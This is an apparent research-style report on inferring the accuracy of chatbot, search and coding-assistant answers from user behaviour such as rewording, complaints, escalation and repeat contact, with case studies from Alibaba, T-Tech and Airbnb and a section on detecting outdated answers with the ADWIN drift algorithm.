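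The researchers' own method gives a language model the query, the summary, a list of the user's actions and the text of any results they viewed or opened. The model first labels each action as a positive, negative or neutral sign of satisfaction, then predicts a rating. In one case, a user searched for "Conference poster layout", had the summary on screen for 42.6 seconds and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". The usual rules would treat the long reading time as a good sign and the new query as a bad one. The model treated the reading time as a sign that the summary was too long, and the new query as a sign that the user had adopted its advice about layout. The user had indeed complained that the summary was too wordy, and had not ticked the option for an answer that missed the point.

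After training, this method reached a correlation of 0.46 with users' ratings, the highest of the methods tested, but that leaves almost four-fifths of the variation in ratings unexplained. Data on what users did helped modestly. A version without special training reached 0.35 with only the query and the summary, and 0.41 when it also had the behaviour data. The ratings came from a pop-up questionnaire, so they represent only the users who chose to answer it.

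All these ratings measure satisfaction. The Pew study neither collected ratings nor checked accuracy, so it can't show whether the people who ended their sessions had correct answers. Someone who believes a false summary has as little reason to keep searching as someone who has read a true one. Checking the summaries afterwards would not fully settle this, because Chapekis and colleagues collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April for searches that people had made throughout March. Google may have shown those people different text, or no summary at all.

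Audits, by contrast, check answers for errors but don't record how users respond to them. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery examined the claims in Google's summaries for 55,393 trending queries. They submitted the queries themselves, so they had no data on how ordinary users reacted to the answers. To connect errors with behaviour, a search company would have to save the exact text each user saw, record what they did next, and have reviewers check a random sample of the answers that people left without a click.

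## What users write and do after a chatbot's answer

People often comment on a chatbot's answer in their next message, for example by thanking it, complaining, or asking for something it left out. These comments can be more informative than clicking or leaving the chat, because users sometimes say what was wrong with the answer. An operator has to separate the comments from ordinary messages and then decide whether each one is about the answer's accuracy or the user's preferences.

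### Five kinds of feedback

*Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) divides such comments into four negative kinds and one positive kind. To see how common each is, one of the researchers read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models. Removing offensive and non-English conversations left 223, and 77 of these contained a total of 101 cases of feedback. The table gives the count for each kind and an invented example from the shop whose assistant still gives the old 30-day returns period.

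| Kind of feedback | Cases | Example | Bearing on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | 37 | "How many days do I have to send shoes back?", after a first attempt | Weak: the answer may have been true but beside the point |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | 18 | "No, it's 14 days now" | Strong if the correction concerns a fact, none if it concerns taste ("No, I wanted a shorter answer") |
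| Pointing out an error, without a correction | 13 | "That's incorrect" | Moderate: the message doesn't show which part is wrong |
| Asking for clarification | 24 | "Does that include sale items?" | Weak: something is missing, but the rest may be right |
| Praise | 9 | "Great, thank you!" | Very weak: customers also give thanks for the old 30-day answer |

The last column is an interpretation, because the researchers did not check whether the answers were correct. It fits what Kim and colleagues found at Naver, where users tended to reword their prompts after uninformative replies and to make direct comments after untrustworthy ones.

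An earlier taxonomy had a category for users who ignore an error and carry on. Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped it because readers cannot identify such cases from the text unless someone has separately marked the error. They did look at a sample of 100 chatbot conversations from 2019 in which annotators had marked the errors. These conversations contained 48 errors but only 11 pieces of negative feedback. Even if each piece of feedback referred to a different error, users objected to fewer than a quarter of the errors.

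Users sometimes correct a chatbot because they have changed their minds. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue*, a 2026 paper on users who contradict their own earlier requirements, found that language models often misclassify these contradictions as normal conversation. A program that reads only the latest message could therefore mark an answer as wrong when it had followed the original request.

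### How well programs find feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' first detector used a language model to mark feedback in a conversation and classify it. It marked 134 passages, 58 of them correctly (a precision of 43%), and found 58% of the real cases. Many of its mistakes were debatable. One user asked a chatbot how it worked, got a general description and then wrote, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The detector labelled this a request for missing information, while the researchers considered it a new question.

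For a more demanding test, Liu and colleagues annotated every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of the messages at each later point in the conversation contained feedback, as did 109 of the 111 messages from the fifth onwards. Their GPT-4o-mini detector found 69% of the cases when given short extracts that all ended in feedback. On the full conversations, its recall fell to the 36% mentioned earlier, and its precision was 61%. Judging by the published counts, more than 60% of the messages in that test contained feedback, so picking messages at random would have been about as precise.

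Feedback appears so often partly because Liu and colleagues defined it broadly. They counted messages such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", in which the user asks for an improvement without calling anything wrong. About 92% of later messages contained feedback in the conversations they annotated from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower definition on 10,000 WildChat exchanges, and its classifier labelled 17% of follow-up messages negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral. An operator therefore can't compare feedback rates from two detectors without knowing what each one counts as feedback.

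Missed feedback also lowers the measured reaction rate. If users object in writing to 30% of wrong answers and the detector finds 36% of those objections, the operator will log objections to only about 11% of wrong answers.

Newer detectors are more precise when users object openly. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to label 489,283 pairs of answers and follow-up messages. If an assistant claims that an official notice sets Friday as the application deadline, a user who asks "Where does it say that?" is checking the claim, and one who replies "The notice says Monday" is challenging it. A reviewer examined 200 messages with each label and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones. Biswas and Lin did not measure how many checks and challenges the model missed, so it is unclear whether its recall is also better than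 the earlier 36%.

When users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of their messages checked or challenged it. The rest are labelled "accepting", which means only that the user carried on without visible objection. Users often had little to check against, since nearly a third of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority but only 1.3% contained a web address. Checks and challenges were concentrated in certain conversations, so an operator who counts messages may count the same sceptical user many times.

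Dissatisfaction that users don't express openly is much harder to detect. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) tested a classifier on conversations in which users had to write a comment whenever they saw a bad reply. Including the user's next message raised its balanced accuracy from about 75% to 95%. On conversations without that requirement, a related score rose only from 65% to 71%. Studies that ask people to comment are therefore likely to overstate how well detection works on ordinary traffic.

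GPT-5.1 scored about 26% on the precision–recall measure that Saito and colleagues used for detecting dissatisfaction in their ChatGPT conversations when it saw only the user's next message, compared with 18% for guessing. Adding the chatbot's reply lowered the score to about 20%. The best scores, about 33%, came from a much smaller model trained for the task and from a program that looked for unusual changes from one user message to the next. For example, one user asked for an Instagram profile text for a shop selling Apple Watches, then replied only "SHORTER". The dissatisfaction is easier to detect when this reply is compared with the longer first request.

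Even correctly detected feedback can be misleading. Liu and colleagues found users praising models for complying with improper requests. Peng and colleagues found users complaining when a model had rightly refused a request, and their program identified about 572 such complaints in a dataset of 186,000 examples. Both problems are easier to handle if the operator analyses conversations about forbidden requests separately.

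### What users know that an automated judge misses

A complaint is useful evidence of an error if acting on it improves the answer. To test this, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, once using the complaint and once using only the original question. A reward model, a program trained to score answers by human preferences, scored the version based on the complaint higher only 19% of the time, or 48% when it was also given the complaint. Complaints therefore seemed to be of little use.

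Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the automated judging was at fault. They first planted errors in answers. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so that it would delete every account. A model then tried to improve each answer, with or without a simulated user comment explaining what to fix. Because the researchers knew what each error was, they could ask a judge model whether the revision had removed it.

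They then turned to real conversations, where many complaints reflect personal preference. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then object that it should have been vegan. In the taxonomy, this counts as pointing out an error with a correction, although the recipe may have been a good answer. A language model classified 47.9% of the negative feedback as applying to every user who asked the same question. A human reviewer checked 165 of these classifications and agreed with 86%. The researchers kept only the feedback classified as applying to everyone.

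The table shows how often the revised answers fixed the problem. The last column gives the share of cases in which a judge preferred the revision that used the comment, counting only cases where that revision succeeded and the other failed.

| | Fixed without the comment | Fixed with the comment | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
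| Planted errors, small model | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Comments helped both models, but they helped the small one more. In a smaller test with planted errors, merely pointing out that something was wrong raised the small model's success rate by about 10 percentage points, and naming the problem raised it by about 17. Explaining the fix raised it by 32 points in the main test. A bare "that's incorrect" is therefore worth recording, though a correction is more useful.

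The figures for real complaints are less reliable than those for planted errors. When people checked a sample of the judge's verdicts on whether a problem had been fixed, their agreement was high on the planted errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On real complaints it was only 0.24. The increases from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53% could be far from the true values, and so could the judge's 34% and 54%, because the same verdicts determined which cases belonged in that column. The judge was also checking whether a revision addressed the complaint, and addressing a mistaken complaint could make a correct answer wrong.

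The planted errors give stronger evidence that automated judges overlook mistakes. The judge chose the original answer over a copy that differed only in the planted error at least 96% of the time, but when it compared two full revisions by the large model, it chose the correct one only 55% of the time. Revisions made without a comment contained more style changes, and the judge seems to have given these too much weight.

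The researchers also found that a model is worse at judging errors it can't fix itself. The large model, acting as judge, chose the correct revision in 88% of cases where it could fix the error without help, and in 72% of cases where it needed the comment. A user may know something that neither the model nor the judge does, such as what happened when they ran the code. At the shop, a customer who had just been refused a refund would know that "30 days" was wrong, even if an AI judge still relied on the old help page.

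Not every complaint is a sign of error. Biswas and Lin found that 92% of the messages a detector labelled as challenges were real challenges. If 48% of those would apply to every user, only about 44% of the labelled messages point to a fault that others would share. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different collections.

### Scoring the whole conversation

Some programs estimate satisfaction from a whole conversation instead of looking for individual comments. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, used about 2,100 conversations that participants had rated from one to five. A language model given the transcripts identified the higher-rated of two conversations 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

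Gooding and Grefenstette also built a model that ignores the wording. It converts each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that messages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then measures how much the chatbot repeats itself, how far the conversation drifts from the user's goal and how long each side takes to reply. This model was right 68% of the time, and combining it with the transcript reader raised accuracy to 80%. In one conversation, the assistant misidentified a television episode and apologised twice in similar words before the user gave up and changed the subject. The measures could pick up the repetition and the sudden change without an explicit complaint. However, some of the measures use a goal that participants wrote down in advance, which a live chatbot rarely has.

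Finding the particular reply that disappointed someone is harder. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested several automated judges on 6,474 replies that users had rated. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are high only if both are high. Judges without information about the user scored between 0.17 and 0.30 at finding dissatisfying replies. A judge that also had the user's past ratings and conversations scored 0.37.

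Part of this improvement comes from knowing how generously the user rates. A method that reused the user's score from a similar past exchange had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual ratings, almost as high as the best judge's 0.36. Adjusting for this generosity makes satisfaction estimates more accurate, but it doesn't show whether an answer was true.

Conversations with coding agents, which write and run code for the user, record actions as well as words. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied more than 36,000 sessions with the coding agent OpenHands, only about 5% of which users had rated. They trained a model to predict the ratings from 15 features, including the user's mood, signs that the agent had misunderstood, and whether the agent had pushed code, meaning uploaded it to the project's shared store. The model's predictions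 had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings. Three language models that read the full record did worse, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.23. Pushing code was among the most useful features, but on its own it had a correlation of only 0.12 with the ratings.

Both long and short conversations can indicate dissatisfaction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, found that estimated satisfaction fell as coding conversations grew longer and turned to correcting errors. In the OpenHands data, users rated GPT-5 lower than Claude Sonnet 4 and sent it 32% fewer messages, apparently because they gave up sooner.

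A classifier may also measure something other than what its name suggests. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label conversations as completed, partly completed or not completed. The two researchers estimated that they would agree with 72% and 81% of its labels, respectively. After looking at the disagreements, they concluded that the model was mostly detecting whether the user had a concrete task. Someone who only types "Hi" has nothing to complete, so counting that conversation as a failure would not help the operator find wrong answers.

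### Copying, regenerating, editing and undoing

Chatbots can also log when a user copies a reply or asks for a new version. There are few published figures on how accurately either action predicts a bad answer, and both actions are ambiguous. People may regenerate a reply because it was wrong or because they want to compare alternatives. A participant in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of tools for commenting on chatbot replies, liked to "comment and regenerate", so regenerating can be part of a complaint. Users may copy a reply because it was good enough to use, or copy a sentence to check it elsewhere or point out what is wrong with it. The operator usually can't see what happens to the text once it leaves the chat window.

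Coding assistants provide a longer record because the user works in the same program. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) defines the accept rate as the share of suggestions that the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. The cancel rate counts explicit dismissals, such as pressing Escape, but not cases where the programmer keeps typing. An explicit dismissal is more likely to show annoyance than continued typing is.

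Programmers also accept suggestions more often when these arrive at a convenient moment. In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) built a filter that decides when to request a suggestion, using signals such as typing speed and movement between files but not the code itself. The acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2% over four months of use. Because the filter only controls when suggestions are requested, this rise doesn't show that the suggestions became almost twice as good.

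Users edit accepted suggestions too often for an edit to be a reliable sign of error. In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), participants on average accepted 18.4 suggestions and modified accepted code 17.7 times. The researchers also tracked how often participants accepted code and then deleted it, which is closer to undoing the acceptance. To connect these actions with correctness, they planted incorrect suggestions and recorded who accepted them. An operator could do the same in a test with volunteers, where a planted error would do no harm.

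GitHub also measures how many characters of an accepted code suggestion are still in place 30 seconds later. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes an experiment in which GitHub removed a specialised completion model. Accepted suggestions fell by 22%, and characters still in place after 30 seconds fell by 19%. The 30-second count can catch only mistakes that a programmer notices almost at once.

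How much suggested code survives to the end of a task also reflects users' trust and habits. *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025) measured how much code from Amazon's assistant remained in participants' finished work. The share rose from 39% in the first task to 58% in the second and 66% in the third, even though the tasks became harder. The researchers suggest that participants grew more confident in the tool. Only 38% of the suggested comments survived in the first task, possibly because people used them as instructions for generating code and then deleted them.

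Over weeks or months, programmers change code for many reasons besides errors. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026), participants eventually changed 74% of the generated code they had added to their projects, after about 15 days on average. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 open-source projects and found that programmers did not modify code from AI agents sooner than human code. A file's size and recent changes were better predictors of whether someone would modify the agents' code than the code itself was. Wrong code in a rarely edited file may therefore last longer than correct code in a frequently edited one.

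The content of an edit is more informative than the fact that someone made one. Suppose the shop's staff use the assistant to draft emails. Adding a greeting reflects taste, but if several of them replace "30 days" with "14 days", their edits reveal the error and supply the correct answer.

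## Escalation, repeat contact and ratings in customer service

Unlike most chatbot operators, customer-service departments have records of which customers ended up talking to staff, which came back with the same problem and sometimes what staff found when they looked into it. Escalation and repeat contact can therefore point to wrong answers, but both also depend on how the company has set up its service, such as how easily customers can reach a person.

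### Who starts an escalation

The customer, an algorithm or a supervisor can start a transfer to staff, and each reveals something different about the preceding answer.

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a chatbot that hands the chat to an operator when the customer presses "issue not resolved" or asks for one. Pressing that button straight after an answer is fairly direct evidence that the answer didn't help. A request for a person is weaker evidence, because some customers ask for one before the assistant has answered anything, and others need something only staff can do.

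The reason an automated system transfers a chat depends on its rules. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants at the bank Nubank that transfer a chat when a case falls outside their instructions, when they can't retrieve the necessary data or when confidence in the reply is low. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Airbnb sends identity checks and other safety-sensitive topics to staff regardless of the model's output. Transfers like these are poor evidence that an earlier answer was false, because they reflect the limits of what the assistant can or may do.

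Other algorithms look for frustration, which is closer to the customer's own judgment but often appears late. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, had three language models read failed support conversations and rate how relevant each turn was to the failure. The models rated only 4.7% of turns as highly relevant, and the first such turn came on average 73% of the way through the conversation. By then the assistant may have given several answers, and an alert doesn't show which one was wrong.

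Supervisors who watch live chats can catch errors that the customer has not noticed. For example, a supervisor who knew the new returns policy could step in when the AI gave the old 30-day limit, even if the customer had just said thank you. But supervisors can't watch every chat. They may also step in because of the customer's tone rather than a wrong answer, so the operator needs them to record a reason.

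After any of these transfers, the next reply comes from someone who may be able to check the facts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. A customer had paid 653 but was refunded 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. A worker then took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and paid the rest. An operator can find errors like this one by comparing the AI's last answer with what staff said next, unless the staff rely on the same outdated help page as the AI.

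### Containment and deflection

Containment is the share of conversations that end without a transfer to a person. Deflection is the share of requests that would have reached staff without the AI system. An operator can measure containment from the log but has to estimate deflection, for instance by comparing the number of phone calls before and after launch.

Neither measure requires the customer's problem to be solved. All 1,000 chats in which the shop's assistant wrongly answered "30 days" could count as contained, because at that point nobody had a reason to ask for a person. Even the chats of the 40 customers who later argued with staff by phone or at the counter would count as contained, unless the shop linked those chats to the later contacts. At the technology company T-Tech, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, track repeat contact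 separately from the share of conversations closed without an operator, because a conversation can close without resolving the customer's problem.

Vendors often advertise a "resolution rate", whose meaning depends on what they count as a resolution. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its support assistant, Fin. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer says the answer helped and "assumed" if the customer leaves without asking for more help. According to Intercom's help page, a frustrated customer who leaves counts as an assumed resolution unless Fin detects the frustration and escalates. A customer who asks for a person can also count as resolved if the system first requests some details and the customer doesn't reply.

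Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, a feature request from one of Intercom's business customers, Osmundsen (2026) asked for a report that would also count people who open a new conversation within a chosen period. He pointed out that even a customer who confirms a resolution may later find that it didn't work. Intercom marked the request as released in June 2026. A company comparing vendors should ask for the recontact rate, and for separate figures for confirmed and assumed resolutions.

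### Why few escalations can mean good or bad service

If only 5% of the shop's chats reach a person, the answers may be good, the shop may have hidden the "talk to a person" button three menus deep, or customers may have given up and closed the chat. The escalation rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Other records can help tell these explanations apart. Many requests for a person but few transfers suggest the route is blocked. If customers leave while waiting for staff or filling in a form, they have probably given up. If both requests and transfers are rare but calls and emails about the same issues are common, customers have found another way to reach staff. When the button is hard to find, fewer customers will request a person than want one. To check for this, the shop could show the button prominently to a random group of customers and see how many use it.

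Airbnb's figures show that an assistant's escalation measures can change a lot without a matching change in how often its answers are correct. In a trial with 2,674 users, a redesigned assistant offered to connect people to staff in 2.49% of its replies, down from 9.56%. Replies that routed people to staff at their own request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, but the rate of actual transfers hardly changed, at 8.20% compared with 8.56%. In a separate test on about 1,000 past messages, AI judges marked 91.7% of the new system's replies as correct, compared with 92.6% for the old one.

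Much of the drop in offers to connect customers with staff came from a change in the system's design. In the old system, the model that wrote the reply could add a phrase about contacting staff, while the new system has to decide separately to escalate. An analyst who treated these offers as a sign of wrong answers would have reported a dramatic improvement. Escalation can also fall when an assistant gains new abilities. Once Nubank's assistant could reissue bank cards, customers who needed a new card no longer had to go through staff, whether or not its other answers had improved.

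### Ratings and repeat contact at Alibaba

Wang and colleagues studied repeat contact and ratings in a field experiment on Taobao in August 2024, covering 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an AI system that handled some standard requests, while the others handled all their chats themselves. Customers rated 17% of chats, and 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. The 43% does not measure the AI's error rate, because only 5.8% of chats were of a type the AI could handle, and some of those went to workers in the comparison group.

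The researchers divided the AI's chats by type of escalation. They matched each one to a chat that a worker had handled alone, based on details such as the subject, the worker's record and the urgency of the customer's first message. The table shows how the AI chats differed from the matched ones.

| What happened in the AI chat | Share of AI chats | Rating (out of 5) | Repeat contact within seven days |
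|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 35.0% | −0.86 | No detectable difference |
| Algorithm found a request beyond the AI's abilities | 44.1% | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Algorithm found frustration or doubt | 8.6% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Supervisor stepped in | 12.3% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |

When the AI completed a chat alone, customers rated the service much lower but were about as likely to come back. Wang and colleagues conclude that the low ratings probably reflect how the AI communicated, since it seemed to resolve issues as well as the workers did. If so, an operator who used ratings to find wrong answers would have flagged many adequate ones.

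This doesn't show that the AI's answers were as accurate as the workers', because nobody checked the answers. The AI and the workers also followed the same standard procedures, so an outdated procedure would have led both to the same wrong answer, with no difference in repeat contact. Errors that customers discovered after more than seven days would not count.

The matching creates another difficulty. Alibaba randomised the workers, but the type of escalation depended on how each chat went. Chats without an escalation seemed to go smoothly, while the matched human chats include some that ran into trouble. The AI could therefore have performed somewhat worse even though repeat contact was equal. The randomised comparison covers all the chats the AI was eligible to handle, escalated or not. Ratings there were 0.41 points lower and repeat contact was 2.3 points higher, though the difference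 in repeat contact could be due to chance. Analysing the data by hour instead of by day gave a statistically significant increase of 2.5 points.

An algorithm started the emotional escalations after detecting frustration or doubt in the customer's messages. The study has no separate category for customers who asked for a person, so the 8.6% is not the share of customers who wanted one. The AI's answers alone also can't explain the six-point rise in repeat contact. Workers who took over these chats made less effort to find a solution and sent fewer messages, 8.9 on average compared with about 10 after other escalations. Some customers may have come back because the worker didn't solve the problem either.

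### Comparing the signals with checked errors

In T-Tech's experiment, Stoianov and colleagues randomly assigned customers with questions about a referral bonus programme to an old scripted bot or a new AI agent. Each group had more than 17,000 conversations over eight days. Professional assessors, who didn't know which system they were judging, checked a random sample of 747 interactions for errors.

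| | Scripted bot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed interactions with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Closed without an operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customer asked for an operator | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Average rating (out of 5) | 4.45 | 4.38 |

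Errors fell by almost two-thirds, yet customers asked for an operator just as often and their ratings did not improve. Only repeat contact and the share of conversations closed without an operator changed as expected. If fewer errors were the only reason repeat contact fell, the gap between the reaction rate and the false-alarm rate, calculated from the signal-rate formula, is about 31 percentage points for the 48-hour window. That would make repeat contact a useful signal, but the new agent also differed from the bot in other ways that could affect how often customers return.

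Most of the improvement came from a drop in interactions where the system did something unrelated to the customer's needs, from 17.1% to 1.5%. Customers can easily notice such mistakes. Irrelevant advice did not become rarer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about obvious failures than about plausible false answers like "30 days".

The share of conversations closed without an operator was a less reliable guide when T-Tech compared several AI agents in an earlier trial. Two of them had similar critical-error rates, 2.8% and 3.1%, but closed 78.6% and 82.2% of conversations. The agent T-Tech chose had a critical-error rate of 0.9% but closed 84.4% of conversations, only slightly more than the second agent.

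Ratings also lagged behind checked quality at the food-delivery company Keeta. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, repeatedly retrained a support model on its own failures. Inspection by another AI model found that the support model's failure rate fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for the commercial model it was meant to replace. Customer satisfaction rose from 4.6 points below the commercial model's to about the same level.

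A company can raise its AI's ratings without improving its answers. Gupta and colleagues note that sending hard cases or frustrated customers straight to staff usually does this. If 80 easy chats average 4.5 and 20 hard ones average 2, the overall rating is 4. Transferring the hard ones to staff raises the AI's rating to 4.5.

### Linking a late complaint to the answer that caused it

Most of the shop's customers who discover the wrong returns period complain weeks later by phone or at the counter, where nobody has the chat in front of them. To connect such a complaint to the answer, the shop could do the following:

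1. Save each answer's exact text with the time, the topic and the customer or order number.
2. Record the same number and topic for phone calls, emails, counter visits and refused returns.
3. For each new contact, search for earlier answers to that customer on the same topic within a fixed window.
4. Have a reviewer check those answers against the policy in force when the customer received them.

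The last step matters because "30 days" was the right answer until 1 March. Jiang and colleagues likewise judge each failure at Keeta by the rules in force when it occurred. Including refused returns in step 2 lets the shop find errors even when the customer doesn't complain.

The window should depend on how long customers need to discover an error. Suppose the shop compares 1,000 customers who got the wrong returns period with 1,000 who got the right one, and counts how many contact it again about returns through any channel:

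| Window | After the wrong answer | After the right answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 days | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 90 days | 140 | 80 | 60 |

A seven-day window like Alibaba's would miss the error. A 90-day window finds no more disputes than a 30-day one, but doubles the number of false alarms. T-Tech's customers could evidently discover problems sooner, as the difference in repeat contact between the two systems was 3.7 points after 24 hours, 5.2 after 48 hours and 2.9 after five days.

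Using separate time windows for repeat contact can also reveal effects that a single window would hide. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an earlier Alibaba study of workers who used AI as an aid, counted customers who came back within ten minutes separately from those who came back between ten minutes and three days later. In one of five groups of workers, AI use raised the rate of return within ten minutes by 3.5 percentage points but had no detectable effect on the rate of later returns.

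A longer window delays the results. With a 30-day window, the shop can't judge an answer from 25 March until 24 April. If it includes answers less than 30 days old in its figures, recent weeks will look better than they were, because some customers haven't yet had time to return.

Matching contacts by issue involves a similar compromise. A broad label such as "returns" also covers people who ask when their refund will arrive, while a narrow one misses disputes that staff have filed under "complaints". An order number is more reliable, if the customer gave one in the chat. Reviewers should check samples of both the matches and the returning customers whom the system did not match. When several earlier answers fit, they should check all of them. In the Air Canada case, a seven-day window would have linked the chat only to Jake Moffatt's refund application, which looked routine, and not to the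 screenshot he sent 86 days after the chat.

Even perfect linking finds only customers who leave a later trace, which in the shop's case is 60 of the 1,000 who read the wrong answer. Customers who switch to another company leave no trace either, so a falling repeat-contact rate may partly reflect their departure. Airbnb follows up with some customers after reviewing flagged conversations. To learn about customers who leave no trace, a company would have to contact a random sample of people whose conversations nobody had flagged.

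## Detecting answers that have gone out of date

When an answer goes out of date, users start to react differently to the same text. An operator can look for that change without knowing the correct answer. For example, when a shop cut its returns period on 1 March, its assistant kept answering "30 days", and an answer that customers had accepted in February began to draw complaints. If the answer had been wrong from the start, it would have drawn complaints all along, and its complaint rate would show no sudden change.

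The error rate for a single answer is 0% until the fact changes and 100% afterwards, so the signal-rate formula gives a rise in the signal rate from the false-alarm rate f to the reaction rate s. If users reword their question after 10% of correct answers and 30% of stale ones, the rewording rate rises from 10% to 30%. The operator can measure f from the answer's own history instead of estimating it separately.

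### Tracking the words that users add

Kiseleva, Crestan and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling and Detecting Changes in User Satisfaction*, applied this idea to a commercial search engine. One of their examples is the query "CIKM conference", which refers to an annual computer science meeting. In 2013, people who typed it were satisfied with a link to that year's conference site. In 2014 they wanted the new site, and if the search engine still showed the old one, they searched again with "2014" added. The method finds such cases in six steps:

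1. Record each query, any term that users added to it, and the pages they clicked.
2. Take one month as the reference window, and calculate how often users added each term to each query.
3. Do the same for a recent window, the two weeks after that month.
4. Raise an alarm if the figure for any term differs between the windows by more than a threshold.
5. Output the added term. If one page received more than half of the clicks after the rewording, output that page too.
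6. Move forward a month, so that the second month becomes the reference, and repeat.

The output also helps the operator correct the answer, because the term "2014" shows what has changed and the clicked page probably contains the current one. A fall in a term's use also triggers an alarm, though only a rise suggests that users are missing something.

### How large a change has to be

Some terms will become more common by chance, so the threshold has to depend on how many queries the windows contain. Kiseleva and colleagues took theirs from ADWIN (adaptive windowing), an algorithm that Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. ADWIN reads a stream of values, such as 1 for a query that the user reworded and 0 for one that they did not. It works like this:

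1. Add each new value to a window of recent values.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, and compare their averages. Do this for every possible split.
3. If any two averages differ by more than the threshold, drop the oldest values and check again.
4. Otherwise keep everything and let the window grow.

The window grows while nothing changes, which makes small changes easier to detect, and shrinks after a change so that old data do not distort the new average. The analyst does not have to guess in advance how quickly facts will change.

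Let n₀ and n₁ be the numbers of queries in the older and newer parts, n their total, and δ (delta) the acceptable risk of a false alarm. The simpler of ADWIN's two thresholds, which *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) restates, is:

threshold = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

This version allows for the largest variation that the data could have. The other version uses σ², the variance actually observed, and is usually better for rare signals in long logs:

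threshold = √( 2σ²·ln(2n/δ) / m ) + 2·ln(2n/δ) / 3m

Kiseleva and colleagues printed a formula that mixes the two. It includes the variance but keeps other parts of the simpler version, so its threshold is too low for ADWIN's guarantee against false alarms to apply. This may be only a misprint. The table applies all three formulas to a jump in rewording from 10% to 30%, with δ at 0.1.

| Older and recent queries | Simpler threshold | Threshold with variance | As printed by Kiseleva and colleagues | Does a 20-point jump raise an alarm? |
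|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 and 1,000 | 8.7 points | 6.8 points | 4.0 points | Yes |
| 40 and 10 | 69 points | 103 points | 81 points | No |

With 40 older and 10 recent queries, the second threshold is above 100 points, so no change could trigger it. Such a strict threshold is reasonable here because the jump is based on only seven rewordings, four among the 40 older queries and three among the ten recent ones. If those seven had fallen at random among the 50 queries, three or more would have landed in the last ten about 13% of the time. Under the simpler formula, the operator would need about 650 older and 165 recent queries to detect the jump.

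Kiseleva and colleagues used ADWIN's threshold but replaced its flexible window with a fixed schedule, which never tests the second half of a month as recent data. If a fact changes on 16 October, the first two weeks of October look normal, and the method then uses the whole month as its reference for November. Half of that reference already contains the new behaviour, so the apparent jump is only about half its true size. The researchers list flexible windows as future work.

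### How often the alarms were right

The researchers ran the method on more than 60 million log entries from US users, covering September 2013 to February 2014. Three annotators judged whether each added term could reflect a real change in what people wanted. The researchers used 30% of these judgements to choose δ. Accuracy was 65% with δ at 0.05, 68% at 0.1 and 66% at 0.3, so the choice made little difference. They picked 0.1 and used the remaining judgements for the final test:

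| Users who made the rewording | Alarms judged correct | Suggested pages judged relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–1,299 | 98% | 100% |
| 800–999 | 67% | 81% |
| 500–799 | 80% | 85% |
| 250–499 | 82% | 91% |
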